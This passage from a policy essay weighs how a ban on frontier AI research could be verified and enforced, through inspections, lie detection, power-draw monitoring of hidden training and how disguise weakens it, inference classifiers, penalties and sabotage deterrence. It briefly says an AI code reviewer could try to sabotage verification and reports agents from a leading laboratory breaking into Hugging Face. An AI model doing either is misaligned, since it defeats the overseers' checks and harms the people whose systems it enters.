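Article IX would allow officials to monitor the employment of people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked in related fields. The version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds their "whereabouts". A change of job is a useful clue and not very private. Tracking the movements of thousands of people who aren't suspected of anything would be much more intrusive, and an authoritarian government could use the same system against its critics. Inspectors would keep most of the benefit if they could monitor employment freely but needed a warrant for anything more.

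### Challenge inspections

Article X also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. The procedure would work as follows:

1. A country asks for an inspection, or the technical body's analysis points to a suspicious site.
2. The Executive Council considers the evidence and approves the inspection by consensus.
3. The host country must give inspectors access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
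4. Inspectors approved by both the host and the country that made the request examine the site. They report to the council only what is relevant to the treaty.

Each country would have to accept at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changed the limit by consensus.

Under the draft, a leading state could block an inspection of itself. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and nothing stops a member from voting on its own case. Either could therefore refuse an inspection on its territory, but together they could order one in Britain or Brazil. A host country could also delay an inspection by objecting to particular inspectors, although the technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved ones.

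These inspections are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but with the voting rule reversed. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Copying that rule exactly would not work in a council of two, because neither member could vote. Negotiators could instead give the United States and China an automatic right to inspect each other, up to the annual limit. Both might dislike this, but a right to inspect is of little use if the suspect can refuse.

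If a government vetoed an inspection, its rival would not know whether the government was cheating or protecting an unrelated military secret. Defenders of the veto can fairly reply that a refusal would still be suspicious and that neither power would sign without a veto.

Inspectors need good evidence before they request a visit, because visiting 1,000 possible sites at the annual limit of 20 would take 50 years. A day's notice is long enough to delete files, but not to move a large cluster unseen.

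Scher also suggests search warrants for properties, files and computers. Researchers usually keep notes and records of their experiments, so a search might find written evidence. Warrants might require approval from an international judge whom the host country had accepted in advance, and the judge could refuse searches meant to harass critics or steal technology.

### Interviews and lie detection

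Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked in related fields. Conflicting accounts of a project would give inspectors a reason to investigate further. The interviews could fail if researchers rehearsed a simple story. A researcher's own government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but its presence could frighten someone who wanted to talk. Private meetings of the kind Baker and colleagues propose would be safer for the researcher.

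Scher suggests sponsoring research into lie detection, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the technology. The best-known existing method, the polygraph, records bodily responses such as heart rate while someone answers questions. National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) shows what might happen if an employer tested 10,000 staff, 10 of whom were spies:

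| Setting of the test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

Guilty people, like dangerous research plans, are so rare that false alarms far outnumber them. The calculation assumes an accuracy score of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The council thought real screening was very unlikely to be that accurate.

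If 50,000 AI researchers took the sensitive test and 50 of them were secretly doing forbidden work, it would catch about 40 and flag about 8,000 innocent people. Evidence from the National Research Council suggests that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react as liars do, so foreign researchers might be especially likely to be falsely flagged in a country that distrusted their home country.

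A failed test is better evidence of guilt when investigators already have good reason to suspect someone. If half of those tested were guilty, most people who failed would be guilty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), the department stopped in 2006 using polygraphs to screen people without a specific cause. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. That is reasonable only if no one can lose a job over a failed test and investigators have a better way to check the result.

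### Resident auditors and records

The United States and China could also place full-time auditors in organisations likely to do restricted work. Auditors could attend meetings, talk to staff, and compare a laboratory's plans with its daily work. There is a good precedent in the American nuclear industry, where government inspectors have worked full time at every commercial power plant since 1978.

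Research is harder to supervise than a reactor because an auditor would have to judge whether a few lines of code amounted to a better training method. Auditors would provide useful evidence about work at a declared site, but none about sensitive work that staff did secretly elsewhere.

Companies would also worry about theft, since a Chinese auditor at OpenAI or an American one at DeepSeek would see valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that national verification offices could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews, and the same approach might work for audits. Alternatively, volunteers could work in physical isolation and send out only short findings.

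Record-keeping would intrude less. Laboratories could keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of chip use, and show selected records to inspectors on request. Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. These statements would not stop a determined liar, but a law could make signing a false one a separate offence, easier to prove than a breach of the research rules.

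Scher also considers monitoring software on researchers' work devices, which many companies already use to prevent leaks. Sharing the data with outside inspectors would be new. Besides showing who had broken the ban, the data could just as easily reveal who had spoken to a journalist or a union. Automated analysis would reduce the number of people reading private messages, but the law would also have to forbid using the data for anything other than enforcing the ban.

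Inspectors could also test a laboratory's models. If compute and research were both restricted, a large unexplained improvement would suggest that somebody had broken the rules, although such tests are too unreliable to prove it.

### Automated code review

Inspectors could use an AI system to examine a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only whether these appeared to show a violation of the rules. For example, the system might report that a program contained a new training algorithm without revealing how the algorithm worked. Companies already use AI to find bugs and security flaws, so part of the technology exists.

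A clean report would show only that the reviewer had found nothing forbidden in the code it received. Inspectors would still have to check that the laboratory had submitted all its code. The reviewer might also misunderstand an unfamiliar method, or a programmer might trick it. Scher adds that the reviewing system could try to sabotage verification.

Baker and colleagues compare AI auditors with human auditors and fixed software tests. Fixed tests are predictable, but their designers have to anticipate every case. Human auditors can follow up on something odd, but they remember the secrets they see. AI auditors could also follow up, and inspectors could erase the AI's memory afterwards. That would be an advantage if AI auditors were reliable enough. For now, a human should probably check anything an AI auditor finds before it leads to an accusation.

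### Training runs

Researchers working in secret may eventually need more chips than they can hide. Scher thinks they might develop a method on a small secret cluster and then try to use it in a larger, monitored data centre. Inspectors who reviewed the training code there could stop them from using it, even if they never found the original project.

The draft treaty's approval process for larger runs already includes this review. The technical body could also approve small changes in advance, ask for copies of the model during training, and pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

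This is one of the more promising checks because it does not depend on finding the researchers. It would fail if they had a large hidden data centre or if the method worked in training runs too small to need approval. Reviewers might also mistake a new method for an old one, particularly if the improvement came from the data. Scher notes that data improvements are hard to define and that methods for proving which data a model was trained on need more work.

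Inspectors also need to know that the chips ran the code they reviewed. One approach is to rerun randomly chosen parts of the work on trusted chips and compare the results. Suppose a rerun always exposes a false record. If 30% of a data centre's records were false, nine random checks would give at least a 95% chance of finding a false one. If only 0.03% were false, inspectors would need about 10,000 checks for the same chance. The second case is the realistic one for research, because a small experiment would need only about 0.03% of a large company's computing capacity for a day.

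Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They think their proposed external devices would work best where a small amount of undeclared computing does not matter much. The devices may be good enough for enforcing a cap on training, but this limitation is a serious weakness in enforcing a research ban.

### Chip activity

Inspectors could look for undeclared work by measuring electricity use. Training usually alternates between heavy calculation and communication among chips, so its power use rises and falls in a recognisable pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warned in April that nobody had systematically tested such methods against deliberate evasion, but researchers have since begun to do so.

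The newest test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours. A program learned how the current varied during permitted work and raised an alarm when it differed. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

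The method works only if the reference recording contains nothing but the permitted work. If the operator secretly ran training while inspectors were making the recording, the program could later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson also tested the method on only one chip, with a small model of 168 million parameters.

Sensors on every chip would be expensive, so a meter for a whole building would be easier to introduce. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method detected at least 87% of training runs over a full day, even against the most effective disguise they tried. In small tests, that disguise roughly doubled to quadrupled the compute needed for the same result. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

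A more basic limitation for a research ban is that that simulation tested whether the meter could detect one dominant training run. The hidden run used 90% of the power drawn by AI work, and smaller training runs continued in the background even when nobody was cheating. A small forbidden experiment could therefore be mistaken for one of those background runs.

Permitted and forbidden research might produce much the same electrical pattern, so even with perfect sensors, inspectors could not determine from the readings alone whether an experiment was legal. They could use sensors to enforce a rule against all training on certain chips, but would need the code to enforce a narrower rule.

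Engineers are also working on ways to link chips to their declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording digital fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched those fingerprints. This could expose undeclared work but would not show whether the declared work was allowed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust, where they could check sensitive records without revealing them.

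Article VII of the draft treaty requires operators to switch off their chips if the technical body decides that it cannot verify their use well enough, which could happen if the verification technology is unfinished. The article also allows less physical access to sensitive facilities, such as military ones. Governments would probably insist on this, but a state might also hide forbidden research in those facilities.

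### Classifying inference

If AI systems can do research, inspectors also need to know what people are asking them to do. Classifiers could scan users' requests, the models' answers and any tools the models use for signs of forbidden work. AI companies already scan for some kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons. Scher thinks adding AI research to these scans would be fairly easy, but proving to outsiders that everything goes through the classifier would be much harder.

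Users might disguise a forbidden project or divide it into harmless-looking requests. They could also run a downloaded model on unmonitored chips. Inference needs few chips, so Scher says this check would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored nearly every relevant cluster.

The treaty's drafters wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for running them to substantially advance superintelligence. That judgement is harder to defend now that METR has found that AI assistance probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A ban may therefore need working inference monitoring from its first day.

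It would also be the most intrusive check, because people discuss their health, work and politics with AI systems. If a service handled a billion requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would receive 100,000 innocent requests every day. A second automated check could remove most of them, but might also discard some real violations.

Scher suggests automated classifiers that protect privacy by default and pass only suspicious cases to people. That would limit casual snooping, but a government could still change a classifier to look for political dissent. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides inspect the design of monitoring devices and that several parties approve any enforcement action. Requiring the same approval for changes to the classifier would make secret misuse harder, but it would not help if all the governments involved wanted to suppress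 the same speech.

The alternative is to let chips run only approved models that cannot do AI research. Inspectors would not have to read anyone's conversations, but they would still rely on the same imperfect tests of ability. The rule could also exclude many good coding assistants. Software companies have tried similar locks to stop people copying films and music, with poor results.

### Combining the checks

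Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three independent checks each catch 30% of violators. A violator's chance of escaping all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so together the checks catch about 66%.

Checks that fail for the same reason catch fewer. Suppose half of all violators are closed teams that escape every check, while each check independently catches 60% of the others. Each still catches 30% overall, but together they catch only 47%:

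| How the checks overlap | Caught by all three together |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | 66% |
| Half of violators escape every check | 47% |
| They all catch the same violators | 30% |

Whistleblowing, interviews and resident auditors all depend partly on somebody revealing the truth, so a small, loyal team could defeat all three. A check on training code would probably help more than another kind of interview. Baker and colleagues point out that tampering with chips or sensors usually takes people, who might report it. Technical checks can therefore make human ones more effective, at least while tampering still requires people.

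Using more checks also produces more false alarms. If each of the three checks independently flagged 5% of innocent laboratories, at least one check would flag about 14% of them. Treating every alarm as a violation would therefore punish many honest researchers, but acting only when all three checks flagged a laboratory would catch only 2.7% of violators if the checks were independent.

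## How would a ban be enforced?

A country would probably enforce a ban within its borders mainly through licences and regular inspections, with prison for people who deliberately cheat. Enforcement between countries is much harder, because nobody can safely force the United States or China to comply.

### Penalties

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, people could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, this penalty would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. Both penalties also cover attempted violations.

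The sponsors compare the prison term with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and the comparison is roughly right. American law sets a maximum of 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear programme, but a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon.

Dissolving a company would punish many people who had done nothing wrong, so prosecutors might hesitate to ask for it. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice. The firm had about 28,000 US employees. It collapsed, and in 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. A dissolved AI company would also leave behind its model weights, which creditors would want to sell unless a court ordered them destroyed.

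Other laws rely on fines. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) describes a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would require companies to submit their most powerful models to federal testing and fine them at least $1 million a day if they did not comply. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, about the price of 12,000 H100s in 2025, and a leading laboratory might treat that as a business expense. Fines under the EU's AI Act scale better with company size, because the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

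| Penalty | Example | Works poorly against |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Sanders-Casar bill | Violations that are hard to prove |
| Forced dissolution | Sanders-Casar bill | Companies too important to close |
| Fines | Hawley bill, EU AI Act | Companies that expect to earn more by cheating |
| Loss of a licence | Charters in the Sanders-Casar bill | People who never apply for one |
| Loss of public funding | US biology policy of 2026 | Privately funded laboratories |

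Licences work best for frontier companies, because a regulator can refuse a training plan before anyone has done anything wrong, and a company with customers and investors has a lot to lose if it cannot operate. Casar told Roll Call that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Aircraft and drug makers need approval before they sell a new product. But licensing would not stop a secret group with 16 chips, and only a criminal law could apply to them.

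### Intent and recklessness

Criminal law usually considers what a person knew or wanted. Someone acts intentionally if they aim to break the rule, and recklessly if they know of a substantial and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway. Someone who should have noticed the risk but did not is only negligent. Reason points out that the Sanders-Casar bill's criminal penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations.

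Whether the law requires intent or only recklessness matters a great deal when nobody can be sure what a training run will produce. Suppose a team wants to build a better coding assistant, but forecasts a 20% chance that the model will also be able to automate AI research, an ability the bill forbids. The team trains the model anyway, and it turns out to have that ability. If the law required intent, the team could probably escape conviction by showing that it had hoped for a different result. If recklessness is enough, the team's members could go to prison, with their forecast as evidence that they knew the risk.

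There is a good case for including recklessness. Most people who fear superintelligence expect it to come from developers who are trying to make something useful, so a law limited to deliberate wrongdoing would miss the main danger. But a recklessness standard could cover everyone who works on frontier AI, since they all know there is some risk. American courts generally leave juries to decide what counts as a substantial risk, and a jury may accept a lower probability if the possible harm is worse. A 1% chance of catastrophe might be enough, though nobody can estimate such chances reliably.

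A recklessness standard could also make companies less candid, because an engineer who writes a memo about a possible danger creates evidence that the company knew of it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making it an offence not to assess the risk, and by protecting companies that report their assessment to the regulator and follow the regulator's decision.

Nuclear law offers only limited help. The American ban on atomic weapons covers people who *knowingly* take part in developing one, but it is hard to build a bomb without knowing it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published their safety protocols and transparency reports. A court applying that bill would at least have a harm to examine,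 whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would punish people before any harm had occurred.

The level of fault required for punishment could sensibly depend on how clear the rule is. A developer can calculate whether a training run will exceed 10^24 FLOP, so punishing a reckless breach of that limit is fair. For a rule as vague as the treaty's "materially advance", prosecutors should have to show that the researcher knew the work was forbidden.

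### Does the threat of punishment work?

Economists often model crime as a choice. A person compares the gain from breaking the law with the expected penalty:

**expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of the penalty**

A 2% chance of a 20-year sentence and a 40% chance of a one-year sentence both have an expected penalty of 0.4 years. In the simplest version of the model, they should deter people equally.

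The evidence suggests that likely punishment deters more than severe punishment. Nagin's research review, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught matters most, and that making a long sentence longer has little or no effect. In Richmond, Virginia, longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on killings. Under a California law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, the threat of a short but nearly certain stay in jail was very effective in getting people to pay overdue fines.

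Raising the maximum sentence for illegal AI research from 5 to 20 years would probably achieve less than hiring more inspectors. The chance of punishment depends on detection, prosecution and conviction. If investigators found 40% of secret projects, prosecutors charged half of those, and juries convicted in 70% of those cases, only 14% of projects would end in a conviction.

NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* adds that punishment may not deter at all if its likelihood is below some threshold. A small team with a 5% chance of exposure each year would have about a 40% chance of being exposed within ten years, but it is unknown whether 5% a year is above that threshold for AI researchers.

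These studies mostly concern street crime. Nagin notes that people who are caught also lose their reputation, friends and jobs, and that these losses may far exceed the legal penalty. AI researchers with well-paid, lawful careers have more to lose than most offenders, so a modest chance of arrest may deter them better than the studies imply. It would deter researchers less if they believed their work would save lives, or if their government had ordered it.

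Research on corporate crime is closer to the case of AI companies, and it gives little reason to expect punishment alone to work. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime prevention, reports that punitive sanctions had no significant effect on company-level offending in a combined analysis of ten studies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) pooled 58 studies and found that regulation was the only single approach that significantly deterred companies, though not consistently. Combinations of approaches had a consistent effect. The most promising regulation involved regular inspections and some cooperation with the industry or education for it.

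People also obey laws for reasons other than fear. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) describes deterrence as a costly way to achieve small gains in compliance and says that other approaches can do at least as well for less. Tyler's earlier work emphasised legitimacy, the idea that people are more willing to obey authorities they consider fair. A ban with clear boundaries and a right of appeal might therefore need fewer inspectors than one that researchers thought arbitrary.

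#### How much research would stop?

Little evidence supports Scher's guess that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. The only study he cites on why people obey prohibitions is an earlier review by Nagin, which does not measure the effect of outlawing a large and profitable profession. The draft treaty requires each country to prohibit and prevent the research but does not specify penalties.

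Even if the guess is right, progress might not fall by as much as effort. Researchers usually pursue the most promising ideas first, so removing 90% of them may remove less than 90% of the progress. The table shows two possibilities, starting from methods that improve threefold a year:

| Remaining effort | Yearly gain if progress is proportional to effort | Yearly gain if it is proportional to the square root of effort |
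|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 42% |
| 1% | 1% | 12% |

Secret researchers would take a little over three years to match one year of the field's earlier progress if they advanced at 42% a year, and a century if they advanced at 1%. AI agents could also replace some of the researchers who stopped, and the threat of prison would not deter the agents.

### Paying researchers to do other work

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It began funding work in 1994. Scientists proposed civilian projects, and the centre paid them directly for the days they worked. Over about two decades it funded more than 2,500 projects and paid tens of thousands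 of people.

The best evidence that this helped comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) found that about a fifth would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and that those who had received Western grants were significantly less willing. But the survey measured only what scientists said they would consider, and grants may have gone to people who already had good prospects at home.

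American government auditors were more sceptical. In 2001 the General Accounting Office found that the State Department did not monitor what the scientists did outside their funded projects. Many worked on those projects only part-time and could continue weapons research for Russia. In 2007 the auditors reviewed projects in a similar Department of Energy programme and found that more than half of the people paid through them had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

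A few departures can also matter a lot. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme helped Iran with explosives from about 1996 to 2002. Russia left the centre in 2015, and its headquarters moved to Kazakhstan.

A similar programme for AI would have to pay much more, since the Soviet scientists were poor and leading AI researchers are rich. Paying all 5,000 or so technical staff at the top AI companies $1 million each would cost $5 billion annually, which is affordable for governments that think the alternative might be human extinction. But many of these people could find good legal jobs anyway, and paying anyone with dangerous skills could encourage others to acquire them. It would be better to fund particular work, such as studying existing models, and to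 offer the most generous terms to people whose skills have few legal uses.

Incentives could also help persuade governments. Scher and colleagues suggest offering treaty members both security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country with no realistic chance of leading in AI might gladly accept.

### What the US government can already do

The American government has not needed a new law to stop companies from offering frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

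An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published in October, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will not see the government's next request as entirely voluntary.

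The episode shows that a government can act within days when it deals with a few known companies. It is weaker evidence about enforcing a ban on research. Export controls could disrupt a laboratory's work because they cover transfers to foreigners, including foreign employees in the United States. But they do not give officials a general power to forbid Americans to train models or run experiments, and they largely exempt published research.

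De facto licensing also lacks safeguards that make a licence tolerable, such as public criteria, deadlines and appeals. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without that information, a company cannot plan around the rules, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are protecting the public or favouring a competitor. Congress could keep the speed of de facto licensing by letting officials stop a release immediately but requiring them to justify the order in court soon afterwards.

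### Making other countries comply

A halt in one country would give others time to catch up. An American pause might gain six months before China caught up, or only about three on more recent estimates of China's lag. Scher and colleagues thought a deal between the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

These figures are not estimates of when a rival would build superintelligence, because nobody knows how far the current frontier is from it. Rivals might slow down if they could no longer copy American methods or train on the outputs of new American models. But an American pause would be hard to sustain politically once another country had clearly taken the lead.

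The draft treaty therefore includes a series of increasingly forceful measures against countries that refuse to join or that break the rules:

1. Diplomacy, with benefits for countries that cooperate.
2. Export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them.
3. Economic sanctions and visa bans.
4. Disruption of the dangerous project, which could mean cyberattacks, seizing chips or, as a last resort, military strikes.

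Export controls are probably the most useful of these, since only a few countries can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Sanctions have a mixed record. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer et al., 2007) judged them at least partly successful in about a third of 204 cases. The political scientist Robert Pape examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. A government that thought superintelligence would bring it decisive power would be especially hard to persuade.

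These measures would work best against countries that are much weaker than the United States and China. If one of those two broke the treaty, the other could impose sanctions only at great cost to itself, and an attack could lead to nuclear war. In practice, each would rely on the other's fear that the treaty would collapse.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states might restrain each other even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, others would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that this threat would deter states from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine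 of mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, then use insiders or hackers to covertly damage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what would trigger each step and to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

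MAIM does not require rivals to trust each other or accept inspectors, and it also applies to the states that sanctions are least likely to influence. But deterrence works only if each side can recognise a dangerous project in time. This is harder than recognising a nuclear attack, because the step from a good AI model to a dangerous one may consist of a new method running in an existing data centre. A state might act too late if it waits for proof, or start a war over a harmless project if it acts on suspicion.

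Governments have launched attacks on weak evidence before. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, which had made a large share of Sudan's medicines. Officials said that a soil sample contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, but the evidence turned out to be much weaker than they had suggested. China, unlike Sudan, could retaliate against the United States for a mistaken strike.

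An attack on a real weapons project can also backfire. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues from Iraqi sources that Iraq had not firmly committed to building a bomb before the attack, and started a much more determined secret programme afterwards. Destroying a data centre would set an AI project back, but its researchers would still know their methods and have a strong reason to hide the next one.

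The risk of acting on mistaken evidence is a good argument for inspections. A state that suspected its rival could ask to inspect the site before taking harsher action, though the draft treaty weakens this safeguard by letting the United States and China veto inspections of themselves. A direct line between the two governments would also help, because an accident or a faulty sensor could otherwise look like an attack.

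### Where talks between the United States and China stand

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk but had not agreed to limit AI research. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). That week President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would stay ahead, Roll Call reported.

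The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that commitment.

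| Subject | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | Announced by the United States in September |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's description, without details |
| AI under human control | In China's account of the November talks |
| People involved in military decisions | Described by Bessent, but not in a written statement |
| Limits on training or research, and inspections | No agreement announced |

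The incident channel may be the most useful result so far, since it could prevent the kind of misunderstanding that makes sabotage dangerous. The rest gives inspectors nothing to check. "Human control" could mean anything from a person approving every training run to a government owning the company that does the training. Still, talks on nuclear weapons also began modestly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed the ABM Treaty.

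### Would a ban drive research somewhere worse?

Opponents of a ban argue that it would move research to secret laboratories or to countries with weaker rules. Today's leading companies publish safety reports, let some outsiders test their models, and have employees who talk to journalists. A secret project would have none of these checks, and the people willing to join it would probably be less cautious than average.

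Restrictions on science move some of it elsewhere. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated that American output in the field then fell 35–40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It later recovered, largely through researchers at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners. The policy left privately funded work legal and did not bind other countries, so it is evidence about the effects of a weak national restriction.

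Supporters of the draft treaty reply that a global ban would leave fewer places to relocate such research, and that frontier research needs large clusters that are hard to move or hide. They can also question how carefully research is done under present arrangements, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from one of the world's best-known laboratories.

A rough calculation favours the supporters if Scher's guess is even approximately right. Suppose total risk is the amount of research multiplied by the danger of each unit. If a ban cut research by 90%, the remaining work would have to be more than ten times as dangerous per unit to increase the total. If it cut research by 99%, the remaining work would have to be more than a hundred times as dangerous. Secrecy probably makes research riskier, but a hundredfold increase is hard to believe.

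The opponents' argument is stronger when a state is doing the secret research. Scher's guess is about total effort, and it would not be very reassuring if most of the remaining effort were in one well-funded military project with thousands of hidden chips. A ban in one country could also push companies and researchers to rival countries without reducing total effort much. Small groups would also have fewer safeguards, but most would lack the chips to build a dangerous model.
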